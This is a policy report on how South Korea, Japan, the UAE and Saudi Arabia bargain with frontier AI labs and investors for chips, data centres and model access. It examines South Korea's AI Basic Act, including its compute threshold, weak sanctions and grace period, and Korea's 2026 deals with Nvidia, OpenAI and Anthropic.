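# How South Korea, Japan, the UAE and Saudi Arabia Negotiate AI Investment and Regulate AI

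## Middle powers, AI labs and the investors behind them

South Korea, Japan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want data centres, chips and access to the strongest AI models, most of which come from American companies. They are also working out how to regulate AI. The companies they negotiate with want money, sites, electricity and customers, and strict safety rules would burden these companies most. This raises the questions of whether governments will keep strict safety rules while negotiating for investment, and what they can still oversee when others control the models, the chips and the permission to export them.

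Frontier labs and frontier-lab financiers do most of the negotiating. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable AI models. Frontier-lab financiers fund these labs or their data centres. The most important financiers here are SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi.

### Four middle powers

A middle power is a state with significant economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI on its own. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Ball similarly describe middle powers as states that have strong institutions and industry but cannot develop frontier AI. They do not decide whether or how others build it, but unlike the poorest states, they have working economies and bureaucracies in which to use it.

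Middle powers have very different bargaining positions. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) separates those that are embedded in the AI supply chain from those that mainly feel its effects. South Korea is firmly in the first group. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. Three firms make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts the shares of the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung at 50% and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of the American firm Micron at 18%.

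Japan sells the machines and materials that other countries use to make chips. The *Market Forecast Report* (2026) from SEAJ, the Japanese equipment makers' association, puts sales of Japanese-made chip equipment at 5.2 trillion yen in fiscal 2025 and forecasts 6.55 trillion in fiscal 2026, largely because of demand for AI servers and memory. At 150 yen to the dollar, the 2025 figure is about $35 billion, roughly a quarter of the $135.1 billion in world sales that SEMI (2026), the global industry association, reported for the calendar year. Digital Today reports that three Japanese companies also hold about 90% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that the most advanced chipmaking requires. Japan is also a source of capital, through SoftBank.

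The two Gulf states play almost no part in chip production. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) ranks the leading five countries in each of ten layers of the AI industry. Japan appears in four layers, South Korea in three and the UAE in one; Saudi Arabia does not appear. Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* lists the Gulf's strengths as surplus capital in large sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that a state owns), energy, land ready for building, and governments that can approve a huge project quickly. The Middle East Institute thinks the Gulf states together could take 5–10% of the world's new AI chips.

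Capital and energy probably give a country less lasting leverage than memory chips do. A lab that falls out with Abu Dhabi can look for money and energy elsewhere, but a new chip factory often takes more than five years to build. The difference matters less in the short run, because the labs are in a hurry.

### Who controls each layer

The supply chain has four layers that bear on these countries: chips, data centres, models and applications.

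American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures more than 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to Tanner and colleagues, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. China does about 90% of the world's rare-earth processing. No country controls the whole supply chain, but the United States has the broadest legal reach over it, because nearly every advanced AI chip relies on American designs and tools, and US export law applies to them abroad.

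Ownership of data centres is more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A data centre in a host country may therefore well belong to an American company. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which convert different AI chips into a number of Nvidia H100 chips by comparing their top speeds on one kind of low-precision arithmetic. The unit is rough because real performance varies with the task.

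OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents in use at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, about 1 million at Meta's lab and 0.62 million at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five labs belong to American companies, so foreign access to their models depends on the US government, which briefly cut off customers abroad from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

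Applications leave the most room for local firms. A company in Osaka or Riyadh can write the software that a hospital or a tax office uses, and Leicht and Ball think that using frontier AI in government and the economy is the race middle powers can win. But an application that sends its queries to an American model stops working if it loses access to that model. Software built on an open-weight model avoids this problem, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines.

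Governments tend to describe efforts at any of these layers as "sovereign AI", meaning AI whose models, data or computing a state controls, in whole or in part. The term is vague unless the speaker specifies which part the state controls. Tanner and colleagues judge that almost no country can feasibly control every layer. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, reaches the same conclusion for most nations after examining India and the UAE.

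### Why the labs need governments

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February, and *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reported $856 billion from a presentation five months later. The largest total, $1.57 trillion, comes from a newsletter's own tally. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic.

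Those contract totals overstate likely spending, because they are face values and include ceilings that a buyer may never reach. 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, reports that Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimates OpenAI's disclosed deals imply $614 billion of infrastructure spending by 2030, and that delays or cancellations could lower this figure. Anthropic has less room to cut its commitments. Based on its share-offering documents, AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of its contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the compute.

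A company with bills on that scale needs investors who can provide very large sums, and there are few outside the big American technology firms. It also needs electricity soon. Tanner and colleagues note that a new power plant or high-voltage line in America or the EU can take ten years or longer to permit. That makes a government that can promise power and land within a year or two attractive. Governments are also large customers, and a contract for a whole civil service brings in many users at once. A stake in a lab is worth more if the lab gets its data centres and customers, so an investor like SoftBank also has reason to press governments for both.

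Some observers think this leaves states as the junior party. In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) argues that private firms established themselves in AI geopolitics before middle powers did, and notes that Nvidia's market value exceeds Japan's annual GDP. The comparison is shaky because it sets a company's total price against a country's income for one year. A better measure of bargaining power is what each party could do without the other, which differs from deal to deal.

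### The kinds of deal

Most of the announcements from Seoul, Tokyo, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh fall into five types, often several in one package.

| Deal | What the country's side gets | What the other side gets | What binds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent or memorandum of understanding: a signed statement of what the parties mean to do | An announcement and a head start in later talks | Publicity, and evidence of demand to show investors | Usually nothing that a court would enforce |
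| Data-centre joint venture: a company that the partners own together | Compute on its territory and a share of the income | A site, power, permits and local capital | The shareholders' agreement, leases and power contracts |
| Government-wide licence for a model | Access for officials, sometimes for citizens, at a bulk price | Steady revenue and many new users | A service contract, with its term and exit clauses |
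| Share purchase in a lab | A claim on the lab's future value; sometimes votes or information | Cash that it need not repay | The purchase agreement; once paid, the money stays |
| Matched investment: a promise to invest in the United States in step with what American firms build or sell abroad | A better chance of chip licences | Capital for American sites | Mainly politics: Washington can slow the licences |

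Nvidia's deal with OpenAI is the standard example of why letters of intent should be treated with caution. Nvidia's letter was for $100 billion, but by early 2026 this had become a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) includes the smaller sum in a $110 billion funding round, alongside $30 billion from SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Nvidia's $30 billion bought less than 4% of the company.

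Anthropic can end even its minimum-payment deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contract value, so a government hosting a data centre for OpenAI may not know how easily its main tenant could leave.

A lab also cannot guarantee access that its own government can forbid. This supports the advice in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) that states aligning with one superpower should, where they can, get a bilateral agreement that spells out access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them. Chatham House treats the UAE as the model of such alignment because it trades capital and energy for access to American AI. It describes Japan as a hedger that mixes suppliers, although Japan also relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for compute.

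### How an export licence works

An export licence is permission from the US government to send controlled chips abroad or provide access to controlled technology there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the list of controlled goods, which includes AI chips whose performance exceeds set limits. Whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

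The exporter, not the host government, applies for the licence, however much the government has at stake. The exporter may be Nvidia, or a cloud company that wants to install chips in its own data centre overseas. Commerce reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and can refuse it, grant it, or grant it with conditions on who may use the chips, how the operator guards them and what the operator must report. The conditions still apply after delivery. Moving the chips to another country can require new permission, and the Bureau can suspend or revoke a licence.

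Because officials have so much discretion, a change of policy can quickly open or close a market. The BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'* reports that the White House eased limits on Nvidia's most powerful chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia around the time of President Trump's 2025 visit to the Gulf. Washington has commercial reasons to allow these sales, and Brookings quotes the administration's aim to "ensure our allies are building on American technology". China has its own licensing regime for rare earths, which the New Lines Institute notes gives Beijing a say over who gets materials that chipmakers need.

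### Safety provisions and the four checks

Chip-security conditions and AI safety rules serve different purposes, though they are easily confused. A safety rule requires an AI company to assess, reduce or report risks from its systems, as South Korea's AI Basic Act does for developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute. A chip-security condition protects hardware. A US licence might, for example, require a Gulf operator to account for every Nvidia chip so that none ends up with a Chinese buyer. The operator could fully comply while hosting a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities.

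To survive, a safety provision must be in force, cover a model on the market and carry a usable sanction, and the regulator must be able to get the information needed to apply it.

The first check also matters for laws that have passed. Countries often begin with a framework law, a general statute that sets principles, institutions and basic duties and leaves the detail to later rules. A duty in such a law may have no content until a ministry issues a decree, which may take a long time. Coverage depends on definitions. Lawmakers commonly single out the largest models by training compute, counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOPs and no developer selling in the country has trained a model with that much compute, the duty applies to no one.

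A sanction fails the third check if the fine is trivial, if the government has suspended it, or if it applies to a paperwork requirement while a breach of the main duty carries no penalty. Information is likely to be the hardest check for a country whose models come from abroad. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A regulator in Seoul or Riyadh who cannot compel an answer has to rely on similar estimates. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests models and advises on their risks, can fill part of the gap if the lab gives it access.

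### When investment talks are to blame

A rule can fail the four checks for reasons unrelated to investment. If a government drops a reporting duty a month after a frontier lab announces a data centre there, the timing alone is weak evidence of a bargain, because these governments have been talking to so many AI companies that nearly any amendment will fall close to some announcement. The timing is stronger evidence if a strict draft existed before the talks, the change came during them, and it removed a duty that would have applied to that investor.

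A minister who tells parliament that a clause had to be removed to secure a named project has given real evidence, though politicians also cite investment to justify what they already wanted to do. Documents such as successive drafts, a company's written comments, minutes of meetings, or a term in the deal that promises lighter regulation are better evidence. Governments publish few of these, and some publish almost none, so a lack of documents proves less in those countries.

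The first rival explanation to rule out is domestic industry. If local developers were already lobbying against the rule before any foreign lab arrived, the foreign deal may have changed nothing. Another is trade pressure, in which case the demand comes from the US government, appears in tariff talks or the text of a trade agreement, and should reach countries that have no data-centre deal to protect. The government may also never have wanted binding rules. Then even the earliest draft would be mild and investors would have had no strict rule to weaken, but the outcome would be the same lenient law alongside large foreign investments.

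## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its safety duties for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a framework law that sets up institutions, promotes the domestic AI industry and places duties on companies that provide AI. Lawmakers say 80–90% of the law deals with promotion, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a review for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The rest includes Article 32, which requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute to manage and report the risks. Korean officials called this duty a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), although the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models had applied since August 2025.

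### From 19 bills to a law in force

The National Assembly merged 19 bills into one text and passed it on 26 December 2024. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* describes overwhelming support from both main parties, despite the turmoil that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

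The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, had that year to write the detailed rules. It planned to publish a draft enforcement decree by the end of June 2025 but published it on 8 September. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the draft had 34 provisions and followed more than 70 rounds of consultation. A 40-day public comment period on a revised draft began on 12 November. The president signed the final decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, one day before companies had to comply.

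Ministerial notices rank below the decree, and guidelines rank below notices, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Notices bind companies, while guidelines are non-binding but indicate how the ministry intends to apply the law. Much of what the ministry expects from developers of large models appears only in guidelines.

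### What companies must do

The Act applies to companies that develop AI and to companies that build products on someone else's AI. It also covers foreign firms whose systems affect users in Korea, and it exempts AI for defence and national security.

Article 32 concerns high-performance AI, meaning models that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOPs, use state-of-the-art technology, and could have widespread and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. Andrew Eichen, writing for an association of privacy professionals, says the guidelines expect the developer to look for risks such as bias, security holes and misuse, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams must assess those risks, and the company must update the assessment every quarter. After reducing a risk, the company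 must repeat the assessment to check that the measure worked.

The developer also needs a team that watches for safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model or physical harm from its outputs. It must tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident, describe its first response within seven days and report the outcome within 15. It must submit documentation of all these measures to the ministry within three months of determining that its model meets the criteria.

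Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, a category defined by what a system does, whatever its size. The system must be used in one of ten listed areas and be able to significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, transport, school assessment, and judgments such as hiring and lending. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) translates the full list. In 정's *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo gives an example from hiring. Software that corrects typing errors in job applications only assists the recruiter, whereas software that scores and ranks applicants in effect decides who fails.

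Article 33 requires each company to make this judgment itself before launch. The company can ask the ministry to confirm the result, but the ministry's answer does not bind a court. If the system qualifies, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, an explanation of how the system reaches its results, user protection, human supervision, and records that the company keeps for five years. Article 35 only asks companies to try to assess the system's effect on basic rights, but public bodies must give priority to products whose makers have done this assessment.

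The ministry reads the category narrowly. When the Act took effect, it believed that no service in South Korea qualified, because it had in mind systems that decide without human intervention, such as fully self-driving cars. This reading fits poorly with the Hwawoo lawyer's warning that a recruiter who simply copies the AI's ranking has probably not meaningfully intervened.

Article 31 requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and to label generated content. A machine-readable mark is enough for most content, but people must be able to recognise the label on a deepfake. Article 36 requires some foreign companies without a Korean address to appoint a domestic representative, who submits their Article 32 results to the ministry. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists three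 thresholds, any one of which triggers this requirement: annual revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million), AI-service revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of one million daily users in Korea. A foreign lab that opens an office in Seoul no longer needs a representative, but its other duties remain.

Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from a Korean law firm, matches most of these duties to a sanction.

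| Duty | Who must comply | If the company breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice that a product uses AI (Article 31) | The company that offers the product to users | Fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Labels on generated content (Article 31) | The company that offers the product to users | Corrective order |
| Risk management and incident reports for high-performance AI (Article 32) | The developer, or a company that substantially modifies the model | No direct fine; the ministry can order a correction |
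| Safeguards for high-impact AI (Article 34) | Developers and companies that use their AI | Corrective order |
| Domestic representative (Article 36) | Large foreign companies with no Korean address | Fine of up to 30 million won |

A company that ignores a corrective order also faces a fine of up to 30 million won. The duties to appoint a representative and notify users therefore carry a more immediate penalty than the duty to keep a frontier model safe.

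### Which models cross the 10^26 line

Several English summaries, including Eichen's and Lee's, wrongly give the threshold in operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a single chip would take about 2.9 million days to perform 10^26 operations, and a cluster of 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 could do it in under two days.

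The largest labs can therefore easily exceed the threshold, but they can build a frontier model without doing so. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Article 32 does not apply to those models, however capable they are, because it covers only models that meet every criterion.

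"Most" leaves room for a Claude model above the threshold, and other labs may have crossed it too. In September 2025, the ministry said that no Korean or foreign model had reached 10^26 but that it expected some to do so soon, The Asia Business Daily reported. When the Act took effect in January 2026, the ministry still believed that no existing model met the criteria. Neither statement covers the models released since. Article 32 may well apply to a model on the Korean market in December 2026, but probably only its developer could say so with confidence.

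The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of the Korean threshold. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, objects that the Korean threshold ensures "very few models will ever meet the criteria". The American think tank ITIF objects to the method itself, and in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) it calls for amending what it sees as the Act's "blunt regulatory triggers". Kaplan's statement supports both complaints, since even a 10^25 threshold would gradually become less effective if developers kept getting more ability out of each operation.

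The method for counting operations is also unsettled. The ministry's draft notice on Article 32, which was out for comment in August 2026, counts all training-related computing, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task), but lets developers leave out operations that did not substantially contribute to the model's performance. If a lab logged 1.1 × 10^26 operations and excluded 1.5 × 10^25 of them as failed experiments, its total would drop to 9.5 × 10^25 and the duty would no longer apply. The draft does not define a substantial contribution, as the Business Software Alliance, a lobby group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complains in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026).

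Fine-tuning can also place these duties on a company that did not train the original model. Suppose an American lab trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a Korean company adds 1.5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26, above the threshold. If the change is substantial and the model meets the other criteria, the Korean company takes on every Article 32 duty, while the American lab has none. BSA points out that the Korean company would have to assess risks from a training process it never saw.

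That is a fair objection, but under BSA's remedy nobody would have to assess the original model, even though the combined system would be above the threshold. BSA wants the modifying company to be responsible only for the risks its own changes create, and it does not want responsibility for those changes to pass automatically to the original developer. The guidelines give examples of a substantial modification, such as retraining at least a third of a model's parameters or connecting the model to a high-impact system. But neither a developer nor the ministry can rely on these examples in court as they could on a definition in the notice.

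### What the grace period suspends

The ministry has said that it will generally not investigate or fine companies for at least a year from 22 January 2026, except in very serious cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. Legal advisers disagree about whether this grace period covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim list them among the measures it covers, while Eichen warns that the ministry can still issue them. The difference may matter little in practice, because the ministry would normally investigate before ordering a correction.

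The duties have applied since January. A company that has never checked whether its loan-screening system is high-impact AI is already breaking the law, although it is unlikely to face a penalty yet.

The grace period has no fixed end date. It will last until at least January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. Min quotes September 2025 documents in which the ministry described the measure as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". He expected a pause of several years, which has not happened so far. The Stimson Center's Lee argues against an extension and prefers phased enforcement with higher fines.

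### Who asked for softer rules

Pressure from Korean companies is the best-documented reason for the grace period. Businesses had been asking for more time since at least early 2025, and one lawmaker proposed postponing the Act until January 2029. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI startups did not feel ready to comply. The September draft mentioned a possible guidance period, and the November draft promised at least a year without fines. When the Act took effect, the grace period also covered investigations.

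Officials rejected a general delay. *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* (Jie, 2026) quotes Lim Mun-yeong, then standing vice chairman of the presidential AI council, as saying that a delay "would only undermine Korea's competitiveness in the global AI race". The government presumably thought that setting the rules early would give the industry an advantage.

Foreign firms lobbied through their associations. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, objected to the draft decree's transparency duties, its process for deciding what counts as high-impact AI, and its impact assessment requirements. BSA sent comments in March, October and December 2025. Its December submission, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령 (안)에 관한 의견서* (2025), repeated its earlier concerns and addressed obligations that the ministry had newly added. In August 2026 BSA asked the ministry to postpone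 the Article 32 notice until a study group finished reviewing the Act. BSA sits on that group, which the ministry set up in March with academics, industry associations and civil society organisations. BSA expects the group to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion.

The foreign associations did not get everything they wanted. The compute threshold stayed, and the deadline for reporting a serious incident became shorter. The September 2025 package gave developers seven days, according to Baker Botts, but the January guidelines and the draft notice of August 2026 cut this to 24 hours. BSA would like more time, and notes that California generally allows 15 days and requires reports within 24 hours only when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

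There is less evidence that Washington pressed Korea directly on the safety duties. The US Commerce Department's guide for exporters treats the Act as a law to comply with and describes it as more flexible than the EU's. American policy did influence the threshold, since the ministry considered the earlier American standard of 10^26 when it chose the figure, but Korea could copy that lenient rule without being pressured to.

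Investment talks probably don't explain why the Act is mild. The National Assembly set the low ceiling on fines in the original statute, and the 10^26 threshold appeared in the first public draft. The ministry presented that draft as "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Korean data-centre deals with foreign labs may have made ministers less willing to tighten the rules later, but domestic lobbying and the government's own preferences explain most of the outcome.

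Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry representatives said it would harm competitiveness (Lee, 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*). South Korea's human rights commission warned that unclear wording in the decree would create loopholes. Its complaint overlaps with the industry's, since vague rules leave companies unsure what to do and the public unsure how it is protected.

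### Amendments, bills and the November framework

The National Assembly passed the first amendments on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect. Some provisions applied immediately and the rest from 21 July 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that the accompanying changes to the decree create a process for identifying AI products that public buyers should consider first. They also add job seekers, farmers and women returning to work to the groups that the state treats as having difficulty using AI. The new articles in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's official English contents list (2026) cover research institutes and help with the cost of AI products, and all of them are in the chapter on promoting the industry.

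Companies were still asking what the original duties meant. By September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Unsurprisingly, labeling rules generate more questions than frontier safety, since they affect thousands of ordinary businesses.

At a seminar in November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, described a more serious uncertainty, as 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. The Act regulates companies that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own loan-screening model could argue that it provides loans and that its AI is an internal tool. It might then conclude that it need not tell applicants about the AI, and they would have less chance to challenge the result. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not say it was correct. At the same seminar,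 Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly, said the Act did too little to divide liability between developers and operators or to compensate victims. He also wanted lawmakers to assess the effects of any new regulation before adding it.

안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August. Some would lighten duties, such as a bill from Kim Woo-young of the ruling Democratic Party that would exempt simple edits like colour correction from labelling. Others would add duties, including a bill from Kim Hyun, also of the Democratic Party, that would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. A bill from the small Progressive Party would extend the high-impact AI category to systems that assign work or manage staff.

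On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced the bill that bears most directly on frontier models. It would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the present law has no adequate system for managing such models or the cyberattacks they make possible. Officials could designate a dangerous model whatever its training compute, including the Claude models below 10^26. The decision would be theirs, whereas Article 32 begins with the developer's own calculation. But they would need good evidence about a foreign model before they could designate it. By 7 August, seven of the nine bills had gone to the responsible committee and two were still at the public notice stage.

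On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates policy across ministries, approved a framework for AI laws, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they propose new ones. For companies, the emphasis is on clarifying existing requirements instead of adding to them. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's standing vice chairman, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public, as 조 (2026) reports in *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*.

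The government allows some exceptions. It will first consider a separate law for defence and national security, which the Basic Act leaves out. It also allows for separate laws in fields such as AI data centres, where it thinks quick legislation would help the industry compete. If AI misuse begins to endanger lives or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it, the government promises to legislate quickly. That last exception could allow a bill like Kim Sung-won's, but only once the danger has begun, which is late for a rule meant to prevent severe accidents. The committee also created a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI action plan.

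The framework guides ministries, and the Assembly can still pass stricter rules. However, a bill that adds duties for frontier developers now starts without the government's general support.

### Article 32 under the four checks

Article 32 is in force, and the Act and the decree set the basic duty and the criteria. But Article 32 leaves the method of compliance to the ministerial notice, which was still a draft in August. Until the notice is final, the 24-hour reporting deadline and the quarterly risk assessments rest on guidelines that a developer could decline to follow without clearly breaking the law.

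No one can say for certain whether Article 32 applies to any model on the market, and the ministry has not named one. The duties for high-impact AI cover a longer list of uses, but they have a similar weakness as long as the ministry maintains that hardly any Korean service qualifies.

The sanction is very weak. For a foreign company whose revenue is just high enough to require a domestic representative, a fine of 30 million won is 0.003% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum of €35 million is roughly 2,000 times larger. According to the law firm Cooley, the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, and losing access to Korean users would cost a lab far more than the fine. But the penalty for disobeying the order is the same 30 million won, so the order's effect depends largely on whether a company is willing to defy the government openly, and most large companies probably are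 not. During the grace period, the ministry has also largely given up the investigations that would lead to such an order.

The ministry's ability to find out which models meet the criteria is the least certain part of enforcement. It can request data and inspect companies, but it has to know which company to ask. The three-month deadline for submitting documents starts when the developer decides that its model meets the criteria, so a developer that decides its model does not meet them has nothing to submit. Outside estimates are a poor substitute for the developer's own figures, since Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. South Korea's AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2024, could help the ministry judge a model's potential for serious harm, but its tests cannot establish how much compute a developer used.

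## South Korea's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and other investors

South Korea wants foreign AI companies to keep buying its memory chips and to invest in data centres in the country. Announcements often add the two together, so readers can easily mistake chip exports for investment in Korea. President Lee Jae Myung's visit to San Francisco in July 2026 produced a reported $950 billion in partnerships, but most of that is the value of chips Korean companies hope to sell.

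### From Ulsan to San Francisco

Lee's first visit to an industrial site after taking office in June 2025 was to the launch of an AI data centre in Ulsan, a port city in the south-east (김, 2026, *李, 울산 SK 데이터센터 찾아 "세계 AI 경쟁, 속도가 생명*). SK Group, the country's second-largest conglomerate, is building it with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Also in 2025, Samsung and SK signed an agreement to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, according to Ko (2026, *President Lee, biz leaders to meet Nvidia, OpenAI chiefs in San Francisco*). Both groups also supply memory for the AI chips that OpenAI designs for itself.

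In May 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and named Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as partners for memory, storage and logic chips. In June Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Korea and met the leaders of Samsung, SK, Hyundai, LG and the internet company Naver. That month SK Telecom, SK's mobile operator, disclosed a further investment in Anthropic.

The government also announced three "megaprojects" in June: a chip production cluster, data centres, and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and factory equipment. The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026) puts them at over 4,000 trillion won ($2.73 trillion). AsiaOne's *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026), a Reuters story, puts them at more than $576 billion. The figures probably cover different periods or commitments.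 Samsung and SK Hynix are the main companies behind the projects, so the totals are largely corporate plans rather than a state budget.

### What Lee asked for

On 24 July 2026, Lee met separately in San Francisco with Huang, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hock Tan of Broadcom, an American company that designs custom AI chips for large customers. His office had said he would seek "tangible outcomes such as investment partnerships".

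The Korea Times' *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs, calls for greater roles* (2026) describes all four conversations. Lee presented the chip cluster and data centres to Huang and hoped Nvidia would play a greater part in them. Huang praised Koreans' enthusiasm for AI. Lee told Altman that he enjoyed using ChatGPT and asked him, too, to take a greater role in the investment plans. Altman replied that South Korea was one of the most important countries in AI development.

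Lee was more direct with Amodei, asking for Anthropic's "special attention, investment and contributions". Amodei said he hoped to cooperate in areas including data centres, and that Anthropic would sign a memorandum with the science ministry on AI security and the cyber industry. Lee asked Tan for help building a Korean AI ecosystem.

Lee's requests were about money and participation. The account includes no request for guaranteed access to models, information about them, or anything related to the safety duties in the AI Basic Act. Official readouts omit things, but Lee would have had good reason to announce any safety promise he won from Altman. The next day, Lee was due to attend a meeting between the National Pension Service, the world's third-largest pension fund, and American venture-capital firms to encourage investment in Korean startups.

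### What the $950 billion contains

Kim Yong-beom, the presidential chief of staff for policy, gave the total at a press briefing. It appears to combine $200 billion from Samsung's agreement with Broadcom and $750 billion from SK's agreements with several companies. Naver's $10 billion would bring the sum to $960 billion, so the total presumably excludes it or is rounded.

The science ministry listed six agreements, which *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력* (서, 2026) describes in full. *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam, 2026) gives the legal form of the two largest.

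| Parties | What they agreed to pursue | Reported value | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics and Broadcom | Memory and contract chip manufacturing, 2026–2030 | $200 billion | Memorandum of understanding |
| SK Hynix, SK Telecom and Nvidia | Memory purchases, a data centre of up to 2 gigawatts (GW), early access to new Nvidia systems | Over $500 billion | Letter of intent |
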